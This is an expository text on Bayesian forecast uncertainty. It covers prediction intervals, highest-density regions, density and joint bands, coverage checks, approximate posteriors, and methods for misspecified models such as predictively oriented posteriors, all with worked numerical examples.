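Statisticians use "credible interval" for several objects. Vanegas and colleagues apply the term to ranges of both parameter values and future values. In the IBM forecast, Ravagli and Boshnakov apply it to the dashed lines above and below a density curve. The table separates these objects by the question each is used to answer.

| Object | What it contains | Question |
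|---|---|---|
| Parameter interval | A stated share of the posterior draws of one parameter | Which values of φ are plausible? |
| Prediction interval | The future value, with a stated probability | Where will $y_{T+h}$ fall? |
| Highest-density region | The same, in the least total length | Which future values are most likely? |
| Density band | At each $y$, a stated share of the draws' density heights | How much does the curve depend on the unknown parameters? |
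| Joint band | The whole future path, with a stated probability | Will the series stay in this range at every horizon? |

### Finding the endpoints

A 90 percent prediction interval usually runs from the 5 percent point to the 95 percent point of the averaged distribution function $\hat F_N$. There is no formula for these points, but $\hat F_N$ never falls as $x$ rises, so a program can find each one by bisection. For the 95 percent point:

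1. Start from the smallest and largest of the draws' own 95 percent points. The answer always lies between them.
2. Compute $\hat F_N$ at the midpoint.
3. If the result is below 0.95, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

In the three-draw example (φ = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, last observation 4, shock variance 1), the search for the 95 percent point one step ahead starts with the range 3.64 to 5.24. At the midpoint, 4.44, the averaged distribution function is 0.915, which is below 0.95, so the search continues in the upper half. Ten halvings leave a range less than 0.002 wide. The 95 percent point is 4.76, and the 5 percent point is 0.84.

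Averaging the draws' interval endpoints, like averaging any of their quantiles, makes the forecast too narrow. Here it gives an interval of 1.16 to 4.44, the same as the plug-in interval at φ = 0.7. That interval contains only 83 percent of the averaged density's probability.

| Horizon | Plug-in interval at φ = 0.7 | Interval from the averaged density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 to 4.44 | 0.84 to 4.76 |
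| 2 | −0.05 to 3.97 | −0.34 to 4.71 |
| 4 | −1.28 to 3.20 | −1.30 to 4.46 |
| 10 | −2.19 to 2.42 | −2.07 to 3.68 |

One step ahead, averaging moves both ends of the interval outwards by the same amount. Ten steps ahead, it raises the upper end by 1.26 and the lower end slightly, because under φ = 0.9 the series is still likely to be above zero. The averaged density puts 13 percent probability above the ten-step plug-in interval and 4 percent below it. The mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the averaged density gives −2.36 to 3.37, which is about the right width but too low at both ends.

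A forecaster can get a 90 percent prediction interval by sorting simulated future values. With 10,000 values, the endpoints are the 500th and the 9,500th. The 90 percent intervals in *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* come from 1,000 values per horizon, so the endpoints are noisy because only about 50 values lie beyond each one.

The standard error of an endpoint $q$ is approximately the standard error of the distribution function there, divided by the density:

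$$\text{SE}(q) \approx \frac{\text{SE}\big(\hat F_N(q)\big)}{\hat p_N(q)}.$$

The averaged density is 0.090 at 4.76, the upper endpoint of the 90 percent interval. With 10,000 correlated draws equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, the endpoint's standard error is 0.018 if it is found by bisection and 0.030 if it is found by sorting one simulated value per draw. Sorting 1,000 independent simulated values would give a standard error of 0.077. An error of 0.018 changes the probability above the endpoint by less than 0.2 percentage points, so simulation error rarely matters for a 90 percent interval. It matters more for a 99.9 percent interval, because the density is very low at its endpoints.

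### Regions that can split in two

An interval that leaves out 5 percent at each end can include values that are very unlikely. *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* proposes a different summary for skewed forecasts and forecasts with several peaks. A highest-density region contains every value at which the density is at least some threshold $c$:

$$R = \{y : \hat p_N(y) \ge c\},$$

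where $c$ is the largest number that gives $R$ the required probability. Scrucca, in *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, takes this definition from a 1996 article by Rob Hyndman. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the same idea graphically. Lower a horizontal line over the density until the parts of the curve above the line cover the required area. On a grid of evenly spaced values, the steps are:

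1. Compute the averaged density at every grid point.
2. Sort the points from highest density to lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up each height times the grid spacing, until the total reaches 0.9.
4. Use the last height added as the threshold, and join neighbouring grid points at or above it into ranges.

A forecaster can also find the threshold by simulating outcomes from the forecast and computing the density at each. For a 90 percent region, about 10 percent of those densities will be below the threshold. Hyndman's *hdr {hdrcde}* documents an R function that finds the threshold from random numbers. The function accepts either a density or a list of values, but it has to build a kernel estimate from the values first, so a forecaster who already has the averaged density should supply that.

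A region can split when the forecast density has a valley between two peaks, as in the label-switching example, where the one-step forecast is an equal mixture of $N(-2, 1)$ and $N(4, 4)$.

| Probability | Equal-tailed interval | Highest-density region |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.00 to 4.00 | −3.21 to −0.74 and 3.47 to 4.53 |
| 90% | −3.28 to 6.56 | −3.81 to 0.04 and 1.22 to 6.74 |

The 50 percent equal-tailed interval runs from one peak to the other, so it includes the entire valley and cuts both peaks in half. The highest-density region has the same probability but a total length of 3.5 instead of 6.0. At 90 percent it is only about 5 percent shorter than the equal-tailed interval, and above roughly 96 percent the two ranges merge.

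*Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (2014) uses a threshold model to forecast blowfly numbers. The forecast has one peak for the first ten steps and then two, when the 50 percent region splits. A fan chart of equal-tailed intervals would hide that change.

Simulation error can affect whether the region includes a small peak, as *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) points out. In the mixture above, the exact 40 percent region includes a narrow interval from 3.95 to 4.05, where the density is at most 0.03 percent above the threshold. A different set of draws could easily remove this interval or make it several times wider. Plotting the density beside the region makes such cases easy to see.

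Highest-density regions also change with the scale of measurement. Exponentiating the ends of an equal-tailed interval for the log of a price gives the equal-tailed interval for the price, but doing the same to a highest-density region generally doesn't give the highest-density region for the price, because exponentiating stretches some parts of the density more than others.

Ravagli compared 95 percent highest-density regions for IBM's daily price changes with a simpler interval, the average point forecast plus or minus twice the average standard error. The two were similar in calm periods, but the highest-density regions were narrower in the volatile period around observations 250 to 280. Ravagli counts this as an advantage of the density forecast, but narrower regions are better only if they still contain the outcome often enough, and Ravagli doesn't report how often they do. The regions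 also begin at the fifth observation, so the parameter draws must have used later data. The comparison therefore shows how the model fits the series more than how it forecasts.

### What a band around the curve means

The dashed lines in the IBM figure mark a range of density heights, on the vertical axis, whereas a prediction interval is a range of prices, on the horizontal axis. Ravagli and Boshnakov don't explain how they computed the lines, but their procedure stores one density height per posterior draw at every grid price, so the lines are probably the 5th and 95th percentiles of those heights.

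If the lines around the density form a pointwise 90 percent band, then at a price of 350 they enclose 90 percent of the draws' densities. The probability that the price will be near 350 depends on the mean curve, and the lines are not a 90 percent prediction interval for the price.

The edges of a density band are not densities, because the areas under them are not 1. In the three-draw example, the band at each point runs from the lowest of the three curves to the highest. The upper edge follows the curve for φ = 0.5 on the left, φ = 0.7 in the middle and φ = 0.9 on the right. The area under it is 1.62, and the area under the lower edge is 0.42. Neither edge is the forecast under any parameter value, so it makes no sense to calculate a "pessimistic" probability from one of them.

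The band's 90 percent coverage applies at each $y$ separately, so a draw's curve can also leave the band. Suppose the forecast mean has a normal posterior centred on 2.8 with variance 0.43, and the shock variance is 1. Every draw's curve then has a peak height of 0.399. The band's upper edge is below 0.399 everywhere, because fewer than 5 percent of the draws peak at any given $y$. Every curve therefore rises above the band at its own peak.

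Even the mean curve can lie outside the band when a few draws contribute most of the mean density at some point. In the earlier example with explosive draws, 99 percent of the draws had φ = 0.9 and 1 percent had φ = 1.05. Fifty steps ahead, the density at $y = 20$ is about $6 \times 10^{-18}$ for φ = 0.9 and 0.0086 for φ = 1.05. Both edges of the 90 percent band are at $6 \times 10^{-18}$, because 99 percent of the heights have that value. The mean is 0.000086, far above the upper edge. In the normal example, the mean lies outside the band only for outcomes more than 5.7 forecast standard deviations from the centre.

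Adding data affects a density band and a prediction interval differently, as the table shows for the earlier normal example. The second row assumes 100 times as much data, and the third assumes that the parameters are known.

| Posterior variance of the forecast mean | 90% density band at $y = 2.8$ | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.175 to 0.399 | 0.83 to 4.77 |
| 0.0043 | 0.396 to 0.399 | 1.15 to 4.45 |
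| 0 | 0.399 | 1.16 to 4.44 |

As the amount of data grows, the density band shrinks to a single curve, because it reflects only uncertainty about the parameters. The prediction interval narrows by about a sixth and then stops, because future shocks remain uncertain. Running the sampler for longer locates the edges of both more precisely but does not narrow them.

A density band several steps ahead requires the $h$-step density for each draw, because a band made from one simulated path per draw would have substantial width even without parameter uncertainty.

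Density bands are useful for deciding whether more data would change a forecast. The averaged density is enough for decisions about the outcome itself, because it already accounts for the disagreement between draws.

### Several horizons at once

Forecasters often plot the 90 percent interval for each horizon side by side, as a fan chart. The probability that the series stays inside the whole fan is lower than 90 percent, because it could leave at any horizon. If the outcomes were independent, the series would stay inside four such intervals with probability $0.9^4 = 0.66$, and inside 20 with probability 0.12.

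Outcomes at neighbouring horizons are usually positively correlated, so misses tend to occur together, and the probability that all the outcomes fall inside their intervals is somewhat higher than if they were independent. In the three-draw example, the first two values both fall inside their intervals with probability 0.84.

Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, build a band for the whole path with a method by Dag Kolsrud. A version for one series works like this:

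1. For each posterior draw, simulate one path from horizon 1 to $H$, keeping the same parameters throughout.
2. At each horizon, compute the mean $m_h$ and standard deviation $s_h$ of the simulated values.
3. For each path, find its largest standardised distance from the mean,
$$d^{(i)} = \max_{h} \frac{|y_{T+h}^{(i)} - m_h|}{s_h}.$$
4. Let $k$ be the 90th percentile of these distances.
5. Use $m_h \pm k s_h$ as the band at every horizon.

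A path is inside the band at every horizon exactly when its largest distance is at most $k$, so the band contains 90 percent of the simulated paths. Akram and colleagues instead draw the outer envelope of those paths, which is slightly narrower but contains the same paths. When there are several series, the maximum in step 3 runs over series as well as horizons.

For the first two steps of the three-draw example, $k$ is about 1.87.

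| Horizon | Separate 90% intervals | Joint 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 to 4.76 | 0.57 to 5.03 |
| 2 | −0.34 to 4.71 | −0.81 to 4.94 |

Akram and colleagues applied the method to 200,000 simulated paths of the US economy from a model whose interest-rate rule changes when rates are near zero. They plotted one path that stayed inside the joint 10 percent band for all five variables over 20 quarters but left the separate 68 percent intervals in some quarters. Five variables and 20 quarters make 100 separate intervals, and a path falls outside 32 of them on average. A reader of the ordinary fan chart might still have called the plotted path implausible.

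Their method has a weakness when the forecast has two peaks, as their own interest-rate forecast does. One peak is near zero and the other is near the rate that the central bank's usual rule would set. The method treats paths close to the mean as the most plausible, but the mean can lie between the peaks, where the density is low. In the mixture of $N(-2, 1)$ and $N(4, 4)$, the mean is 1, so an outcome of 1 has a distance of zero, although the density there is only 0.035, compared with 0.20 at the higher peak. A small distance therefore doesn't mean that a path is likely, although the band still contains the stated share of paths.

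The standard deviations can also fail at long horizons, where a few explosive draws may dominate them or make the true variance infinite. Replacing $m_h$ with the median and $s_h$ with half the width of the separate 90 percent interval avoids this problem. Steps 3 to 5 work as before.

For a specific question about the path, counting paths is simpler than drawing a band, and it can give probabilities that separate intervals cannot. Akram and colleagues estimated the probability that the interest rate would stay above 1 percent from the second quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2018. It did so in 60,581 of the 200,000 paths, which gives a probability of 0.30.

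### Posterior probability and long-run coverage

The probability of 90 percent for a Bayesian prediction interval is conditional on the data, the model and the prior, and is an average over the posterior. The one-step interval from 0.84 to 4.76 would contain the next value with probability 0.95 if φ were 0.7, but 0.87 if φ were 0.5 or 0.9. The average of the three probabilities is 0.90.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that would fall inside their intervals if the same procedure were repeated on many data sets with the same true parameters. It can differ from the interval's nominal percentage. In the earlier example with one observation of variance 1 and a $N(0, 1/9)$ prior on its mean, the 90 percent prediction interval for the next observation has 91 percent coverage if the true mean is zero, but 79 percent if the true mean is 1, three prior standard deviations from the prior mean. Averaged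 over true means drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 90 percent.

For normal data with known variance and a flat prior on the mean, the 90 percent posterior predictive interval covers a new observation 90 percent of the time, whatever the true mean. With five observations, the 90 percent plug-in interval covers it only 87 percent of the time.

Vanegas and colleagues measured the coverage of 95 percent prediction intervals for threshold autoregressions with two or three regimes and six shock distributions. For each case, they simulated 1,000 series of 1,000 observations and computed intervals for the next ten values. Coverage ranged from 92.5 to 96.9 percent, with no clear decline as the horizon grew. With 1,000 replications, each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so chance accounts for most of that spread.

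The same experiment shows why parameter intervals and prediction intervals need separate checks. The 95 percent intervals for the thresholds between regimes contained the true values in only 31 to 42 percent of the series with two regimes, and in 4 to 19 percent of those with three. The forecasts were hardly any worse for this, probably because the estimated thresholds were usually close to the true ones and a slightly wrong threshold puts few observations in the wrong regime.

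### Checking intervals on past data

With real data, a forecaster can check coverage by repeating the forecast at many past dates, since history can't be rerun with the same parameters. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak describe the usual procedure, in which the forecaster fits the model to the data up to a cut-off date, forecasts up to $H$ steps ahead, then moves the cut-off forward by one period and repeats. They use it to compute forecast errors and log scores. To check coverage, the forecaster also records whether each outcome fell inside its interval, separately for each horizon.

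For example, 123 quarters of data with a first cut-off after 40 quarters and a longest horizon of 4 give 80 forecasts at each horizon. If the 90 percent intervals are right, about 72 of the 80 outcomes should fall inside them. If the misses are independent, any count from 67 to 77 would be unsurprising. An interval with a true coverage of 85 percent would contain about 68, so 80 forecasts are often too few to distinguish it from a correct one.

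At longer horizons the evidence is weaker still, because the forecasts overlap. Four-quarter forecasts made one quarter apart share three of their four future shocks, so a single large shock can cause several misses in a row. Applying the batch-means method to the sequence of hits and misses gives a more realistic standard error if the record is long enough.

The forecaster should count misses above and below the interval separately. Too many on one side suggest that the forecast is off-centre, which the total can hide. To check intervals at all levels together, the forecaster can record $\hat F_N(y)$ for each outcome $y$. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with half between 0.25 and 0.75 and 90 percent between 0.05 and 0.95.

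Coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful. A forecaster could get 90 percent coverage by giving a very wide interval nine times out of ten and a very narrow one the tenth time. The interval score discourages this by penalizing both width and misses. For a 90 percent interval, it equals the width plus 20 times the distance from the interval to any outcome outside it, and lower is better. If the next value in the three-draw example were 5, the interval from 0.84 to 4.76 would score about 8.7 and the plug-in interval about 14.4. If the next value were 3, the plug-in interval would score better, 3.3 against 3.9, because both intervals contain the outcome and the plug-in interval is narrower.

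## When the posterior is approximate or the model is wrong

More draws reduce only simulation error. If the draws come from an approximation to the posterior, their average converges to the wrong density. If the model is wrong, even the exact posterior predictive density can be a poor forecast.

### Three ways to approximate a posterior

MCMC can be impractical when the likelihood has no formula, when the model has very many unknowns, or when the data set is so long that each likelihood evaluation is slow. Martin and colleagues review the approximate methods that forecasters use in these cases.

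Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) requires only that the forecaster can simulate from the model. Frazier, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting*, describe the simplest version:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same length as the real one, using that value.
3. Compute a few summary statistics, such as the mean and the first autocorrelation, for both data sets.
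4. Keep the value if the distance between the two sets of summaries is below a tolerance.

As the tolerance shrinks, the distribution of the kept values approaches the posterior given the summaries, not the posterior given all the data. The two are the same only if the summaries keep all the information about $\theta$, which they rarely do in the models that need ABC.

Variational Bayes replaces simulation with optimisation. The forecaster chooses a family of simple densities, such as independent normals, and finds the member $q$ with the smallest divergence $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior})$. An independent family can't represent correlation between parameters, and when they are correlated the approximation is too narrow. If two parameters have a normal posterior with correlation 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation 0.44 times the correct one.

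A Laplace approximation replaces a density with a normal density that has the same peak and curvature there. Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) applies this approximation repeatedly to models whose many hidden quantities are jointly normal given a few parameters. For each of several parameter values, it finds the most probable values of the hidden quantities and fits a normal density around them. It uses these fits to approximate the posterior of the parameters, then combines the results.

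### What the average then estimates

Let $g(\theta \mid y_{1:T})$ be the approximate posterior. The average over its draws has the same formula as before, but it converges to

$$g(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T})\; g(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta.$$

In the three-value example, suppose an approximation gives probability 0.5 to $\varphi = 0.7$ and 0.25 to each of the others, when the correct probabilities are all 1/3. The averaged density at $y = 3$ converges to 0.339 instead of 0.322. The Monte Carlo standard error still goes to zero, because it measures the distance from 0.339.

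Approximation often causes much less error in the forecast than in the posterior. Suppose the data are 100 independent normal values with variance 1, the prior on their mean is flat, and ABC uses the median as its only summary. The posterior variance of the mean is then about 57 percent too large, but the forecast variance is 1.016 instead of 1.010, because nearly all of it comes from future shocks. The expected log score rises by only 0.003.

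Frazier and colleagues also found, in simulated examples with counts and with a moving-average model, that the ABC posteriors looked very different from the exact ones, yet the forecast densities were hard to tell apart. The exact forecasts had only a minimal advantage in average score, and the ABC forecasts took a fraction of the time. Frazier and colleagues also prove that the approximate and exact forecasts merge as data accumulate if both posteriors concentrate on the true parameter value. *ABC of the Future* (2021) gives a similar comparison for choosing a financial portfolio, where even the simplest form of ABC came close to the exact forecast. The review *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that approximating the posterior doesn't significantly reduce predictive accuracy.

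This conclusion seems too general. In the three-value example, parameter uncertainty adds 0.43 to a shock variance of 1. If variational Bayes understated the variance of $\varphi$ as badly as in the correlation example, the forecast variance would be 1.08 instead of 1.43, losing about 60 percent of the gain from averaging. Hidden states also need more care than fixed parameters. In a stochastic volatility model, Frazier and colleagues could match the exact forecast only by combining ABC for the parameters with a particle filter, a simulation method that estimates the current volatility from all the data.

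Short evaluations can miss a real loss. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2021), in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, found that differences between variational methods often had little effect on forecast accuracy over short test periods, but in some settings had a meaningful effect over longer ones. Noise is probably part of the reason, since in the median example the loss of 0.003 per forecast would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,800 forecasts.

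### Why a wrong model still becomes certain

The posterior ratio of two parameter values is their prior ratio times their likelihood ratio. If one value has an expected log score 0.02 lower per observation than the other, the likelihood ratio after 500 observations is typically around $e^{10}$, or 22,000, in favor of the other. This holds even if neither value is correct. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the value $\theta^*$ whose density has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. The averaged density then approaches the plug-in density at $\theta^*$, so averaging over parameter uncertainty no longer protects the forecast against the model's error. Aitchison's argument for averaging doesn't apply here because it assumes that the model is correct.

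*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using the model $N(\theta, 1)$. In one of its four cases, 1,000 simulated observations come from $N(-2, 1)$ with probability 0.2 and from $N(2, 1)$ with probability 0.8, so the true mean is 1.2 and the true variance is 3.56. With a flat prior, the ordinary posterior for $\theta$ is centred near 1.2 with standard deviation 0.03, so the forecast is almost exactly $N(1.2, 1)$. Its 90 percent prediction interval contains only 65 percent of future values. Its expected log score is 2.70, compared with 1.87 for the true density.

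Fixing the variance at 1 makes this example more extreme than most applications. A forecaster who also estimated the variance would get about $N(1.2, 3.56)$, with an expected log score of 2.05. Estimating the variance removes most of the loss, although the forecast still has one peak and the true density has two.

A wrong model can also make forecasts too wide. Suppose the data follow the earlier AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, and the forecaster fits an AR(1) to a very long series. The posterior of $\varphi$ concentrates on 0.714, the first autocorrelation. The forecast variance equals the mean squared error one step ahead but is 25 percent larger two steps ahead.

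### Choosing weights or parameters by forecast loss

Averaging several models can help, but Bayesian model averaging also concentrates, putting nearly all the weight on one model. Suppose one model always forecasts $N(-2, 1)$, another always forecasts $N(2, 1)$, and the outcomes come from the mixture above. After ten observations, the odds in favour of the second model are typically around $e^{48}$, so the combined forecast is $N(2, 1)$, with an expected log score of 3.02.

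Pooling chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on past outcomes. Here the weights would approach 0.2 and 0.8, so the combined forecast would approach the true density. The *Forecasting* review describes a growing literature on such weights. The weights can be poorly estimated when there are many models and few past forecasts.

Another approach keeps one model but replaces the log-likelihood in Bayes' theorem with a forecast loss. With a proper score $S$ and a learning rate $\lambda$ that sets the weight of the data relative to the prior, the result is called a Gibbs posterior:

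$$g(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t S(p_\theta, y_t)\Big).$$

A forecaster can choose a loss that matches the forecast horizon. If the AR(1) above is scored on its two-step forecasts, the posterior of $\varphi$ concentrates on 0.811 instead of 0.714. The two-step mean squared error falls by about 4 percent, and the two-step variance becomes correct. But the same parameters make the one-step variance about 31 percent too small, so each horizon needs its own posterior.

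*Prequential posteriors* (2025) develops a posterior of this kind for sequential forecasting. On a simulated weather-like system, this posterior gave better long-run forecasts than a standard filter with a misspecified model. But Gibbs posteriors usually concentrate on one parameter value, so their forecasts approach the best plug-in density for the chosen loss, which may be far from the best mixture.

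### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues choose a whole distribution $Q$ over parameter values for the quality of the mixture forecast that it produces. Both this method and ordinary Bayes can be written as minimisation problems. For independent data and a prior $\Pi$, the ordinary posterior minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi),$$

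while the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior, with the log score and the same weight on the prior, minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \int p_\theta(y_i)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi).$$

Ordinary Bayes and the PrO posterior differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. The first averages the log scores of the individual densities, while the second takes the log score of their average. The table shows how much this matters in the Gaussian example, ignoring the prior term, which matters less as $n$ grows.

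| Distribution $Q$ | Average of the scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| All on $\theta = 1.2$ | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 on $\theta = -2$ and 0.8 on $\theta = 2$ | 3.98 | 1.87 |

The single value does better under the first criterion and the mixture under the second. In their experiment, McLatchie and colleagues used a different score, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions through a smooth similarity function. The PrO forecasts followed the shape of the data in all three misspecified cases, while the Gibbs forecasts kept the shape of a single normal density. When the model was correct, the two methods gave similar forecasts.

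Their main theorem compares the PrO posterior with a Gibbs posterior built on the same score. It assumes independent data, a convex score and average scores that converge uniformly over all $Q$. Subject to further conditions on the prior, and for large enough $n$, it covers three cases:

- If the model is correct, the PrO forecast's expected divergence from the truth exceeds the Gibbs forecast's by at most a constant times $\log(n)/\sqrt n$.
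- If some mixture forecasts better than every single parameter value, the PrO forecast has strictly lower expected divergence and approaches the best mixture.
- If some mixture reproduces the truth exactly, the PrO forecast's expected divergence goes to zero.

The rate $\log(n)/\sqrt n$ holds for bounded scores, and for the log score under extra conditions. This rate is too slow to show that the method is harmless when the model is correct. With 1,000 observations it equals 0.22, while the expected divergence of an ordinary Bayesian forecast with one unknown parameter is about 0.0005. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

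The second case also doesn't cover some common errors, such as a model whose shock variance is too large. The PrO posterior can't correct this error, because mixing normal densities with variance 1 can't produce a forecast with variance below 1.

The PrO posterior takes a lot of computation because it has no explicit density for ordinary MCMC to use. McLatchie and colleagues instead simulate a set of parameter values, called particles, that influence one another as they move. In the Gaussian example, they used 32 particles and 4,000 iterations. They say that simple implementations need careful tuning and are infeasible in high dimensions.

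A later paper by McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, makes ordinary MCMC possible by treating all $m$ particles as one large parameter. The joint density of the particles is explicit, and the extra error in the forecast is at most of order $1/m$. The forecast is again an equal-weight average of conditional densities, now over both the draws and the particles. With 32 particles, the chain for an AR(1) with two unknown parameters would have to explore 64 dimensions instead of two.

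### Does this work for time series?

The 2025 theory doesn't cover dependent data. The paper's only example with dependent data is spatial and uses house prices in 506 Boston census tracts. The PrO posterior had a better log score on left-out tracts.

The PrO criterion averages over $\theta$ separately for each observation, just as the likelihood would if every observation had its own $\theta$ drawn from $Q$. In a time series, the spread of $Q$ may therefore represent changes in $\theta$ from one period to the next rather than ignorance about a fixed value. If so, keeping one draw for the whole path would be wrong when forecasting several steps ahead. A forecaster could avoid the problem by choosing $Q$ to optimise the score of the $h$-step density.

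*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) applies the PrO criterion to a hidden state that changes over time. The ordinary Kalman filter updates a normal distribution for the state after each observation, and the variance doesn't depend on the observed value. In the new filter, a surprising observation increases the variance. The table shows the state's distribution after an observation with error variance 1, starting from $N(0, 1)$.

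| Observation | Ordinary filter | PrO filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $N(0, 0.50)$ | $N(0, 0.62)$ |
| 5 | $N(2.5, 0.50)$ | $N(0.96, 3.2)$ |

The larger variance lets the filter adjust quickly if the next observation confirms the change. In 500 simulations of tracking a moving object, the PrO filter did best when the model of the object's motion was wrong. When only the measurement errors were wrong, a filter designed to discount outliers did better. These results are for errors in the estimated position, not forecast density scores. The PrO filter was 10 to 20 times slower than the ordinary one, and Shen and colleagues leave its theory to future work.

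*Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation* (2026) addresses forecasting with misspecified time series models more directly, by tuning the distance that ABC uses to compare data sets so that the resulting forecasts score well. Like PrO posteriors, the tuned posteriors need not concentrate on one value.

### Detecting the problem

The earlier check of intervals at all levels used $\hat F_N(y)$, the probability integral transform (PIT) of the outcome $y$. A histogram of these values should be flat apart from chance variation. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are off-centre. In the Gaussian example, the forecast $N(1.2, 1)$ would have 19 percent of its PIT values below 0.05 and 16 percent above 0.95, instead of 5 percent each.

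One-step PIT values should also be independent of one another, so a flat histogram isn't enough to show that the model is right. The AR(1) fitted to AR(2) data has a flat one-step histogram, but its successive forecast errors have a correlation of −0.21. Its two-step histogram has a hump, with 55 percent of the values between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 50 percent.

At longer horizons, even a correct model produces dependent PIT values because the forecasts overlap. For a random walk, four-step errors have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three periods. The mean of 80 such errors is only as precise as the mean of 20 independent ones, so a test that assumes independence will reject correct models too often. One remedy is to split the forecasts into sets, each containing every $h$th forecast. Eighty four-step forecasts give four sets of 20, and within each set the PIT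 values are independent if the model is correct. The forecaster can test each set at a quarter of the usual significance level.

The forecaster should also average log scores on held-out data separately for each horizon. Krüger and colleagues stress that scores compare forecasts with one another, while PIT histograms can show that a forecast is wrong without comparing it with another. The forecaster can also use an average score as a rough absolute check by comparing it with the score expected when outcomes follow the forecast density. For $N(1.2, 1)$ that expected score is 1.42, far below its score of 2.70 on the mixture data.

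Checks that reuse the fitting data tend to miss problems, so held-out data matter, as Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. They also note that strong dependence makes it hard to construct a suitable held-out set. For time series, the forecaster can use the moving cut-off date described earlier. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the forecasts from the ordinary and PrO posteriors, since a large difference suggests that the model is wrong. To judge what counts as large, they simulate data sets from the fitted model and repeat the comparison on each. This requires fitting both posteriors many times, and their proof that the test has the right error rate covers only regressions that are linear in the parameters.

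Krüger and colleagues warn that a poor approximation to a wrong forecast density can score better than an accurate one. Suppose the exact density under the model is $N(0, 1)$, but outcomes follow $N(0, 1.5)$. A kernel estimate from many simulated values with a bandwidth of 0.5 is close to $N(0, 1.25)$. Its expected log score is 1.63, against 1.67 for the exact density (lower is better), because the smoothing partly offsets the model's missing variance. If the model were correct, the same smoothing would make the score worse by about 0.01. A PIT histogram would show that the exact density is too narrow, and the forecaster could then correct the model's variance instead of relying on the bandwidth.
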